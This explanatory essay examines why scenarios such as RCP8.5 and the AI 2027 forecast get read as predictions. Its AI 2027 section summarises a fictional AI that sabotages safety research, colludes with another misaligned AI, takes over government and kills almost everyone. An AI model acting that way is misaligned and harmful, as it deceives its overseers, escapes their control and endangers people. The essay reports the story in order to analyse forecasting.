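# Reading high-emission climate scenarios and AI scenario forecasts as predictions

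## Scenarios, projections and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent description of how the future could unfold from a stated set of assumptions. Researchers write scenarios about subjects too uncertain to predict outright, such as climate change and artificial intelligence (AI), but readers often drop the assumptions and treat the scenario as a prediction. For instance, some climate papers called RCP8.5, a very high-emission scenario, "business as usual", as if the world were heading there. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put a year in the title of *AI 2027*, their scenario about superhuman AI. Seven months later they added a note, "to prevent misunderstandings", that they did not know exactly when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, would arrive.

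RCP8.5, which dates from 2011, is the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that scientists prepared so that climate modellers could all run the same futures. The number, which some readers mistake for a temperature, is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance that human activity causes. The pathway assumes no climate policy and heavy use of coal. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, place it at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the literature of the time. They also quote Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on emissions scenarios, as saying that it has "never been a likely outcome".

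*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three others, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to superhuman AI. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their best guess and gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", so reading it as a kind of prediction matches their intent, unlike reading RCP8.5 that way. Readers can still easily make a narrower mistake by taking a best guess at one path among many as a confident claim that the world will follow that path on that timetable.

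### What the terms mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research, uses vocabulary that is useful well beyond climate. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. For example, a scenario with several times today's coal use also needs a reason for people to burn that much coal, such as cheap coal, expensive alternatives and governments that allow it. The *Glossary* adds that scenarios "are neither predictions nor forecasts".

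A projection is what a model computes for a given scenario, and it holds only if the scenario's assumptions do. For RCP8.5, the IPCC's fifth assessment in 2013 gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 over pre-industrial levels, with a "likely" range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. The range covers uncertainty about how the climate responds to one fixed set of greenhouse gas concentrations, not whether people will emit enough to produce them. The projection is therefore still conditional, although the range makes it easy to mistake for a forecast.

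A forecast, or prediction, is an unconditional statement of what will happen or how probable something is. The CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, a list from California's utilities regulator that draws on the IPCC, describes a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate the actual evolution of the climate from a particular starting state, over seasons, years or decades. Such predictions usually come as probabilities, because small differences in the starting state can grow. A forecast of 4.3°C of warming is wrong if warming comes to 3°C, whereas a projection of 4.3°C under RCP8.5 is wrong only if emissions follow RCP8.5 and that warming does not occur.

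*AI 2027* is subtitled a "scenario forecast", and it combines the two. It tells a single detailed story, with all the assumptions a story needs, but presents that story as its authors' best guess.

A baseline scenario assumes no new climate policy, and researchers use it to measure the effects of policy. They run a model without the policy, run it again with, for example, a carbon tax, and take the difference in results as the effect of the tax. This comparison works even if nobody believes the baseline will happen, and it is still useful if governments introduce the tax and the baseline doesn't come true. In an earlier glossary, the IPCC (2014) called baselines "counterfactual constructions" and said they are not predictions.

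The phrase "business as usual" blurs this distinction because it can mean either "no climate policy" or "where we are heading". These meanings have always differed slightly, and the difference grows with every policy that governments adopt. The IPCC records a version in which current policies stay in place and recent trends continue, and notes that researchers now use the term less often.

### Who makes climate scenarios

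Several groups work on climate scenarios before they reach the IPCC. The work starts with the Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP), a group of researchers who design a common set of futures for the world's climate models. ScenarioMIP is part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which dozens of modelling centres run the same experiments so that others can compare the results. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the newest design, which grew out of a meeting in Reading in June 2023 and several rounds of outside review. The design is limited to seven scenarios because each one requires a lot of computing from the modelling centres.

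The design is mostly in words, so research teams use integrated assessment models to turn it into numbers. These computer models start from assumptions about population, economic growth, technology costs and climate policy, and calculate the energy use, land use and emissions that would follow. The organisers asked for more than one attempt at each scenario, from which the modellers choose a single run, the "marker", to pass on to the climate models. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) lists the chosen markers. For example, the marker for the High scenario comes from the GCAM model and a storyline of rivalry between regions, and the marker for the Medium scenario comes from the IMAGE model, with climate policies frozen as of 2025.

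Climate models then use the emissions and land use to compute temperature, rainfall and much else. These results are the climate projections, which researchers who study floods or harvests feed into their own models. The whole process is slow. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that the previous round took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the first emissions runs to the last climate runs, and by then several of the years that the scenarios treated as future had already passed.

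The IPCC assesses scenarios that other researchers produce, as part of a literature that now grows by about 50,000 papers and studies a year. In May 2026 a number of news reports and social media posts credited it with ScenarioMIP's paper, and on 20 May it put out a statement that it runs no models, does no research of its own and owns none of the scenarios. The panel could comment on the new design, but van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that its comments counted like any other reviewer's. Science journalists make this mistake too. In the headline of Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*, the scenario is described as the panel's, though the panel did not make it and cannot retire it. The mistake does some harm, because a scenario that seems to come from a UN body with 195 member states looks like an official finding about the future, when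 it is an input that some researchers prepared for other researchers.

All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to farming, economic growth or ecosystems. Van Vuuren and colleagues left the damage out on purpose, because impact researchers will later work it out from the climate projections, and including it at the start would count it twice. So the High scenario, where the damage would be worst, rests on an assumption that its makers know to be false. That is sensible for a scenario meant as input to impact research, but it would be very odd in a forecast.

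### From "if" to "how likely"

A reader who wants a forecast needs a projection and one thing more, and the law of total probability shows what that is. Take a set of scenarios of which exactly one will come true. Then:

P(outcome) = sum over all scenarios of P(outcome given scenario) × P(scenario)

Models produce P(outcome given scenario), the chance of an outcome if the world follows a particular scenario. P(scenario) is the chance that the world follows that scenario.

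Here is an invented example. A coastal town wants to know the chance that the sea will flood its centre before 2100. Under a high-emission scenario the chance is 90%. Otherwise it is 20%. The town's advisers give the high scenario a 5% chance. The overall chance of a flood is then

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.19 = 0.235

or 23.5%. A newspaper that prints "90% chance of flood" has overstated the risk almost fourfold, though every calculation behind the 90% may be perfectly sound.

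The 90% figure leaves out P(scenario), the probability of the high scenario. If that probability is p, the town's overall risk is 0.2 + 0.7p, which is 37.5% at p = 25%, 55% at p = 50%, and 90% only at p = 100%. Anyone who quotes the 90% on its own is therefore treating the high scenario as certain, very likely without noticing.

The high scenario contributes only 4.5 of the 23.5 percentage points of flood risk, but it can still account for most of the expected damage. Suppose a flood would do $2 billion of damage in the high scenario and $100 million in any other future. The high scenario then adds 0.045 × $2 billion = $90 million to the expected loss, and the other futures together add 0.19 × $100 million = $19 million. A scenario with a one-in-twenty chance therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the expected damage, which gives the town good reason to study it but no reason to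 present it as what will happen.

The formula is harder to apply to real scenario sets than to the town's. ScenarioMIP provides no P(scenario). Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they leave anything more exact to later research. A reader cannot simply assign each of the seven scenarios a probability of one-seventh, because the designers chose them to span a range and answer particular questions, and expect those at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle. The designers also grant that the future may fall outside the range, so the seven scenarios do not cover every possibility. In addition, each scenario is a single line on a graph, and there is practically no chance that emissions will follow any one line exactly, so the formula works only if each line represents a band of similar futures.

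That last difficulty is even greater for a story told month by month. The chance that events will match *AI 2027* in every detail is also practically nil, and *AI 2027*, which describes "one of many possible futures", does not suggest otherwise. It makes sense to assign a probability to a broader claim, such as that AI will outperform people at AI research before a given year. Readers have to decide whether they are judging the story or the broader claim.

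### What a scenario is for

How much a missing probability matters depends on why someone wrote the scenario. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Teaching material from Aalto University labels these types predictive, explorative and normative. For the climate and AI scenarios discussed here, the corresponding purposes are guessing the most likely path, exploring a risk and recommending a course of action.

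RCP8.5 and the new High scenario are both used to explore a risk. With High, Van Vuuren and colleagues ask what the impacts would be if climate policy largely failed, what extreme weather would look like at that level of warming, and how far known ways of adapting would still work. Many studies also compare a high scenario with a low one, and Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* explains that a wider gap between the two makes the effect under study stand out more clearly. A researcher can want an extreme scenario for that reason alone. For all these uses, the scenario only has to be possible enough to be worth studying, even if it isn't probable. Even Medium, which carries today's policies forward, is not meant to be read as "most likely", its designers warn. Its purpose is to provide a baseline for measuring the effects of stronger or weaker policies.

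*AI 2027* presents a guess at the most likely path, and Kokotajlo and colleagues asked for it to be judged as one. They wanted predictions concrete enough that people could check "years later who was right". It is therefore fair to ask how probable the scenario is, and to judge it against events as one could not fairly judge a stress test. Prediction was not their only purpose, however. They say they finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way for things to go.

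In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a course of action. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group explains the name Plan A by calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15%, and the chance of an all-out race, which they call Plan D and do not want, at 25 to 50%. The useful objections to Plan A are that it could not work or that another plan would be better, not that it is unlikely to happen.

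## How RCP8.5 was built and came to be called business as usual

The scientists who made RCP8.5 first chose its endpoint, a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, and then searched the published scenarios for a pathway that reached it. This method was new, and it explains much of the confusion that followed.

The IPCC had commissioned the earlier sets of scenarios. Climate modellers could not start until the emissions scenarios were ready, and impact researchers could not start until the climate modellers had finished. Work on the last such set began in 1997, but the IPCC did not have a fairly complete body of results to assess until 2007, when climate modellers already had newer models, according to Moss, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*. In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission another set.

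The researchers who took over changed the order of the work. They would agree on a few levels of forcing and give them to climate modellers immediately, while energy and economic modellers worked out what kinds of society could produce each level. The researchers planned to combine the two sets of results in time for the IPCC's fifth assessment in 2013.

### Four levels of forcing

Published scenarios put forcing in 2100 anywhere from about 2.5 watts per square metre to between 8 and 9, with some higher still. According to van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2011), in *The representative concentration pathways*, the new set had to span that range, with levels about 2 watts apart so that climate models would give distinguishable results. The set also needed an even number of levels, so that nobody could take the middle one for the best guess. After an expert meeting in September 2007 and an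 open review, the group settled on 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5. Many readers still took one of the pathways, the highest, for the forecast.

For each level, the group needed one published scenario with enough detail on gases, air pollution and land use to drive a climate model. Only 32 of the 324 scenarios it reviewed qualified by Moss and colleagues' count, or 37 by van Vuuren and colleagues'. The group chose one from each of four modelling teams.

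| Pathway | Model and country | Climate policy in the scenario | Similar scenarios in the literature of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | IMAGE, Netherlands | Strict | More than 20 |
| RCP4.5 | GCAM, United States | Moderate | 118 |
| RCP6 | AIM, Japan | Some | About 10 with policy, many without |
| RCP8.5 | MESSAGE, Austria | None | About 40 |

RCP8.5 was the only one of the four RCPs without climate policy. Its forcing was higher than in about 90% of the published no-policy scenarios. This doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening, because modelling teams don't draw their scenarios at random from possible futures. They write some to explore extremes, and one team may contribute many variants of the same run.

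Still, the published scenarios show what energy modellers then considered typical. Van Vuuren and colleagues noted that most scenarios without climate policy had carbon dioxide emissions of 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year by the end of the century, close to RCP6. A reader in 2011 who wanted a typical no-policy scenario should therefore have looked at RCP6, but the model run behind it included some climate policy, so it did not look like one.

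### Twelve billion people and a great deal of coal

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, had published the scenario behind the top level in 2007 under the name A2r, as a revision of a storyline from the IPCC's previous set. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes the updated version, a divided world in which poor countries catch up only slowly, countries trade little energy or technology, and each relies on its own fuels.

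Modellers often break emissions down with a formula called the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

RCP8.5 is high on three of these factors and low on one, income per person. Population reaches 12 billion by 2100. Income per person is about $20,000 (in 2005 dollars), well below the median in the literature, but the world economy still grows to around $250 trillion because there are so many people.

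In RCP8.5, energy use per unit of income falls by only 0.5% a year, half the average pace between 1940 and 2000. A dollar of output in 2100 therefore takes about 61% of the energy it took in 2000 (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), compared with 37% at the historical pace (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For an economy of the same size, this difference alone makes energy demand in 2100 about 1.65 times as high. Total energy demand in the scenario almost triples.

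The last factor, emissions per unit of energy, stays high because of coal, whose use grows almost tenfold by 2100. The model calculates the cheapest energy system that fits its assumptions, and several of them favour coal. Easily accessible oil and gas become scarce. Renewable technologies get less than 10% cheaper each time their installed capacity doubles, so they compete poorly. Coal plants improve considerably, and factories turn coal into liquid fuel as oil prices rise.

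By 2100, the world in this scenario emits greenhouse gases equivalent to about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, three times as much as in 2000. Emissions of carbon dioxide alone total about 7,300 billion tonnes over the century. The IPCC based its best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century on the corresponding greenhouse gas concentrations.

"No policy" means only no climate policy. Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would carry out their existing and planned air-quality laws and tighten them as people grew richer, so sulphur dioxide emissions in the scenario fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030.

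The concentrations that would result from a given set of emissions are uncertain too. Climate modellers fed the same fixed concentrations into their models to make their results comparable. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports that when researchers instead started from emissions and had the models calculate how much carbon would stay in the air, carbon dioxide ended up 44 parts per million higher on average, and forcing about 0.25 watts per square metre higher. Somewhat lower emissions than those in RCP8.5 could therefore produce the warming associated with it, so an argument that RCP8.5's emissions are unlikely does not fully establish that the warming is unlikely.

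### From "a" to "the"

The IPCC used the term "business as usual" long before RCP8.5. One of its four 1990 scenarios had that name, and the other three assumed climate policies. Its 1992 set included several business-as-usual scenarios that differed in population, economic growth and technology.

Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "baseline", but in their conclusion they also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario" compared with the literature. This is accurate in context, since it places RCP8.5 at the high end of a large family of scenarios. Out of context, readers can easily take RCP8.5 to be the business-as-usual scenario rather than one of many. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario", which fits the overview paper better than the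 paper on RCP8.5 itself.

People who used the scenario often had no reason to know any of this. Van Vuuren and colleagues left the population and income assumptions out of the downloadable data because other researchers would develop new ones. An ecologist studying a forest's future under RCP8.5 could get the scenario's concentrations, emissions and land use without seeing its assumption of 12 billion people.

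The phrase also meant something different to these users. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, note that energy modellers tend to say "reference case", while "business as usual" remained common among physical climate modellers. It often described the rise in emissions or concentrations since 1950 as if it would continue by itself, which is already close to "the path we are on". Ritchie and Dowlatabadi wanted researchers to stop giving RCP8.5 priority, but the label had become so habitual that they used it for the scenario in one of their own tables, though in quotation marks.

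Outside the journals, RCP8.5 was sometimes presented as a description of the present. *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, a press release from the research centre Woodwell Climate, has both readings in its headline. The researchers noted that total carbon dioxide emissions had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and they judged RCP8.5 the best match up to the middle of the century, though others dispute that judgement. Even if they were right, a good fit in the early decades would not show which pathway the world will follow to 2100, because the forcing in the four pathways hardly differs before about 2035, according to Moss and colleagues.

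### The missing partner

Carelessness with words is only part of the explanation. Researchers needed a no-policy scenario, and RCP8.5 was the only one on offer.

The teams behind the three lower pathways had made baseline runs too, but climate modellers received only their runs with climate policy. Anyone who wanted to know how much climate change RCP2.6 would avoid therefore had to compare it with RCP8.5, which came from a different model and assumed different population, incomes and technology.

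Moss and colleagues warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy case for the other three RCPs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that crop losses are 20% under RCP8.5 and 5% under RCP2.6, but that a no-policy run from the RCP2.6 team would have given losses of 12%. Climate policy then accounts for only 7 of the 15 percentage points between the two scenarios. The other 8 come from the larger population and greater use of coal assumed in RCP8.5.

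Riahi and colleagues did produce a matched set of scenarios by taking the world of RCP8.5 and adding enough climate policy to bring forcing down to 6, 4.5 and 2.6 watts per square meter. The lowest target meant avoiding 87% of the century's carbon dioxide emissions. But these variants appeared in only one paper, and climate modelers used the four official RCPs instead.

The designers had planned to remedy this with a set of stories about society that researchers could combine with the forcing levels. These Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) appeared in 2017, about five years late, after the IPCC had already finished an assessment. Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the CICERO institute in Norway, told Hausfather that by 2019 only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers understood why the two sets existed. In *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, Pielke and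 Ritchie (2020) partly blamed competing demands from different disciplines, which led people to conflate scenarios made for exploration with scenarios made for policy. That explanation fits the history, but the gap in the set also left users with little choice.

A level of 8.5 watts was unusual among the new pathways. Without climate policy, they ranged from 5.0 to 8.5 watts in 2100, and the middle-of-the-road pathway reached about 6.5. Only one of the five storylines, SSP5, could reach 8.5, and modellers had some trouble getting it there. The resulting scenario, SSP5-8.5, succeeded RCP8.5 in the sixth assessment, but it describes a very different world. Population peaks around 2050 and then declines, while very fast economic growth based on fossil fuels makes people rich.

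Van Vuuren told Hausfather that middle outcomes should be more likely because of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent influences tends to land near its average. With two dice, for example, six combinations make 7 and only one makes 12. Similarly, many mixtures of population, growth and technology lead to 6 or 7 watts, while 8.5 requires several of them to push emissions up together. The argument depends on the influences being fairly independent. If slow technical progress, weak trade and heavy coal use tend to occur together, extreme outcomes are more common than the argument implies.

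### The coal critique

In 2013 Justin Ritchie, a teaching assistant at the University of British Columbia, was looking for assignments for his students when he noticed that coal use in the high-emission scenarios began to climb around 2040. He wondered why, and the question grew into his dissertation, according to Bloomberg's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017).

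The answer he reached with his colleague Hadi Dowlatabadi depends on the difference between resources and reserves. Coal resources are all the coal thought to be in the ground, while reserves are the much smaller part that companies could mine at a reasonable cost. In the twentieth century, reserves looked big enough to last more than 300 years at the current rate of production, and energy modellers came to treat coal as a practically unlimited backup for when oil and gas ran short.

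*The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) reports that estimates of the energy in the world's hard coal reserves fell by two-thirds over about two decades, and the supply at current production fell to less than 100 years. Burning all the reserves reported in the late 1980s would have released more than 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with less than 400 billion for those in recent assessments. Mining had used up some of the coal, but the estimates also fell because better surveys and more consistent definitions excluded coal that had never been recoverable.

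Since 2000, coal prices and production had both doubled, yet reserves had declined by roughly 15%. Textbook economics predicts that reserves will grow when prices rise, because poorer deposits become worth mining.

The scenarios assumed the opposite. They drew on a theory from 1997 that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi call "learning by extracting", in which miners improve with experience, so that ever poorer deposits become worth mining over the decades. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi object that nobody had tested the theory against evidence. They also examined 200 no-policy scenarios from the IPCC's fifth assessment, produced with 14 models. The world produced about 150 exajoules of coal energy in 2016. Every scenario had more than that in 2100, ranging from 200 to 1,760 exajoules, with a median of 500.

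Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that RCP8.5 and similar scenarios were "exceptionally unlikely" and should not be a priority for research or a benchmark for policy. They argued that energy modellers had been overestimating future coal use since the 1970s.

The case against a tenfold increase in coal is strong, but reserves alone cannot prove it because they depend on prices and technology. A new way to get energy from deep seams, for example, could enlarge them. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi considered the main candidate, which turns coal into gas underground, and thought it was unlikely to succeed commercially. Modellers have defended high coal use by arguing that it stays within the total geological resource, but companies would also have to spend eighty years mining the coal and selling it at a lower price than the alternatives.

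The finding does not concern how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. Ritchie was anxious that people not take it to mean that global warming "isn't that bad after all", as Bloomberg put it. His later co-author Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, called for the extreme scenarios to be retired for almost a decade before this happened in 2026, but he also stressed at the start of his testimony to the US Senate that human-caused climate change is real and poses significant risks (Pielke 2023).

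### "Misleading", or just a phrase?

The argument reached a wide audience in January 2020, when Hausfather and Peters published the commentary *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* in *Nature*. They asked scientists, communicators and policymakers to "stop presenting the worst-case scenario as the most likely one". They thought current policies were leading to about 3°C of warming, which is well below 5°C but which they still called catastrophic. They worried that exaggerating the likely outcome could make the problem seem unsolvable and lead to poor planning. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian climate service, likewise pointed readers to the International Energy Agency's projections as a more plausible path.

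Hausfather and Peters wrote that RCP8.5 "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year", not that it had always been a bad scenario. Van Vuuren took the same view, pointing to new climate policies and the rapid fall in the cost of solar and wind power since the scenario was published. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that this conflicts with Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's work. If the coal assumptions were wrong from the start, the world was never heading for RCP8.5, so good policy is not what prevented it.

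Both accounts can be partly true. Estimates of coal reserves had been falling since about 1990, so modellers had grounds for doubt before 2011. But nobody in 2011 could count on solar power becoming as cheap as it did, and without cheap solar, coal would have had a better chance of growing, though hardly tenfold. The disagreement matters mostly for who gets the credit, because on either account RCP8.5 was a poor guide to the world in 2100.

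Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, was unimpressed for another reason. In *BAU wow wow* (Schmidt, 2020), he proposed judging a scientific criticism by how much editing it would require, from rewriting every paper down to changing a sentence or two. If the only conclusion was that people should stop saying "business as usual", he wrote, that was "fine with me, but just not very substantive".

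He is right about many papers. A study of how ice sheets respond to the concentrations in RCP8.5 is just as sound without the phrase "business as usual". But if a study subtracts RCP2.6 from RCP8.5 and calls the result the benefit of climate policy, the subtraction has to change along with the label. Any estimate of what a city should expect to spend on flood defences also has to change if it treats the high pathway as the expected one.

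### Counting the papers

Hausfather wrote in 2019 that hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 the business-as-usual outcome. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) called the misuse of scenarios "pervasive and consequential" and ranked it among the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity. They compared it to a case in which breast cancer researchers had worked with misidentified cells.

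The comparison is unfair to most of the research. A laboratory that studies the wrong cells gets results about the wrong disease, but a climate model run with RCP8.5 gives valid results about that scenario. Those results become misleading when someone describes them as results about the likely future.

In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a collection of replies in Issues in Science and Technology, NASA scientists objected to judging research by counting which scenarios it mentions. They pointed out that a mention of RCP8.5 doesn't show whether a paper's findings depend on the scenario being realistic. A search for the name will find papers that treat the scenario as our future, use it as a stress test or mention it only to criticize it. Adding "business as usual" to the search narrows the results but still catches papers that reject the label. A large count shows that the scenario gets a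 lot of attention, but finding out how often it leads to a wrong conclusion would require reading a random sample of the papers and checking how each one uses it.

Other replies defended the label itself. Chris Field of Stanford University and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued that RCP8.5 had long meant a future of fossil fuels without climate policy, and that "business as usual" was at worst imprecise. They said that until recently it was reasonable to expect a no-policy world to look like RCP8.5. That claim is hard to reconcile with the designers' own figures, which put most no-policy scenarios nearer to RCP6. Field and McNutt were more convincing when they argued that a no-policy world remains a useful point of comparison even after the real world has adopted climate policies. They also suggested that warnings about RCP8.5 had helped to bring about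 the policies that made it unlikely. That may be true, but it would be difficult to show, and it would justify the warnings more than the label.

### Why researchers want a strong signal

A climate scientist at Columbia University and NASA, writing in the same collection, agreed that calling RCP8.5 business as usual was "sloppy" and should stop, but was still using the scenario to study what happens as the planet passes successive temperature thresholds. Many researchers also have a statistical reason to use RCP8.5, which is that its strong forcing makes the resulting changes easier to detect. Weather varies from year to year and between model runs, even when the forcing is the same. This variation is the noise, and the change that the forcing causes is the signal. The signal is clear in global temperature but hardest to detect in the local impacts that planners care about, such as rainfall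 in a single river basin, because they are much noisier.

Suppose heavy rainfall in the basin increases by 20% under a high scenario and by 10% under a moderate one, and results typically vary by 20% between runs. Averaging n runs reduces the noise to 20%/√n. If a researcher wants a signal three times as large as the noise, the high scenario requires 9 runs and the moderate one requires 36. Complex climate models need a lot of computing power, so a fourfold difference in runs can determine whether anyone does the study.

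Researchers can then often apply the result to a cooler future. They might take the years in which a run of RCP8.5 passes 2°C of warming and report what they find as the effects of 2°C. The likelihood of the scenario is largely irrelevant to this kind of work, and the NASA scientists expected more of it. However, the four pathways also differ in land use and air pollution, for reasons that have more to do with the four models than with the level of forcing, and van Vuuren and colleagues warned that this could distort such scaling. The method also works less well for sea level, because ice and deep water respond slowly. If the world reaches 2°C quickly, ice has had less time to melt than if it gets there late.

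### The sixth assessment

The first volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment, published in August 2021, reported that the likelihood of high-emission scenarios such as RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 was considered low given recent developments in the energy sector, though it did not assign probabilities to its scenarios. It added that climate projections from these scenarios could still be valuable, because nobody can rule out such high greenhouse gas concentrations while the response of the carbon cycle remains uncertain.

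The third volume, published in April 2022, was firmer. It concluded that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely since the fifth assessment, though still not impossible. It also said that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 are not typical business-as-usual projections and are useful only as high-end, high-risk scenarios. It noted that scenarios without additional climate policy typically lead to less warming.

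## How AI 2027 was written and what its date meant

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* forward from the present, first covering the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the whole draft and started over. RCP8.5's developers, by contrast, chose an endpoint and looked for a path to it.

Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, described the work in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk. He wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard, worked on computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a lot to the story's success. Lifland said that many people talked about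 an AI takeover in general terms but hardly anyone had worked through how one would happen, and that a concrete story gives others something specific to disagree with. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good rival scenarios and invited bets on its forecasts.

Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in August 2021, when he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, praises that forecast as a basically reasonable history of years that had not yet happened, but also lists misses, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. One good result from one forecaster is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works for superhuman AI, which has no precedent. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the new project an "impossible task" and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go.

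They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people. Researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists have taken part in the exercises. The version described on the AI Futures Project's website starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms its best programmers. Such an exercise can suggest what governments might do next, but it cannot test whether such an AI will exist by then.

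### The story and its two endings

In the story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and speed up OpenBrain's research. By early 2027 they can do nearly all of its coding. China steals the company's best model, which tightens its race with the United States. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, each generation helps build the next, and within about a year the company has superintelligence.

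Meanwhile, staff at OpenBrain find signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, it seems to be sabotaging AI safety research. An employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs successors that share its goals and gradually takes over running the economy and government. It makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and this works, although the company has only a few months to check.

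AI 2027 has two endings, a race and a slowdown, which is unusual for a forecast. Lifland told AXRP that, among other reasons, a single ending would have made the authors look more confident than they were. They also wanted to know what success would look like, but found this hard to write. They tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if a few months were too short to make AI safe, but every version needed political cooperation that they found unrealistic. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superhuman AI, was harsher about the slowdown. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a post from the institute, called the race the only realistic path of the two and said the slowdown contained "wildly optimistic miracles". The authors agree that humanity is lucky in the slowdown ending, so it is a mistake to read the two endings as equally likely or the slowdown as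 a plan.

### Why "only a scenario" is no defence

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy in AI 2027 and said that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They therefore cannot answer the objection that it is unlikely by saying that it only had to be possible, as RCP8.5's makers can for their scenario.

They do have a narrower defence, since a best guess can come with little confidence. A weather forecaster asked for tomorrow's highest temperature to a tenth of a degree will name the most likely figure but expect to miss it. In two notes in the later part of *AI 2027*, the authors tell readers that they grow less certain as the story goes on.

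The authors also compared their work to the war games in which the American military plays out an invasion of Taiwan. They repeated the comparison in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a December 2025 reply to a critic of their modelling. The comparison is a good argument for writing the story as a way to explore a risk, but it would apply equally well to a scenario with a 5% chance. An error of two years matters much more in a best guess than in a war game. Because the authors presented the scenario as both, a critic who attacks the date and a defender who praises the preparation can both be right.

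Even the numerical forecasts published with the story depend on some conditions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no pandemic or nuclear war, no serious supply-chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. In climate terms, its model's output is closer to a projection. The paper also gives a separate "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts for politics, the economy and anything else the model leaves out.

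### Where the year came from

When work on the story began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he saw a 50% chance of AGI by then. Lifland recalled on AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to notice its own mistakes and change its approach. Companies had barely begun to train AI on such tasks, so Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI seemed likely to still fall short of the top score after 2027.

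He still gave 2027 in January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that he moved to 2028 in February. The main reason he gave was one of the models that Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic were building for the project. Those models had moved the lead author away from 2027, though many readers later took them to be the source of that date.

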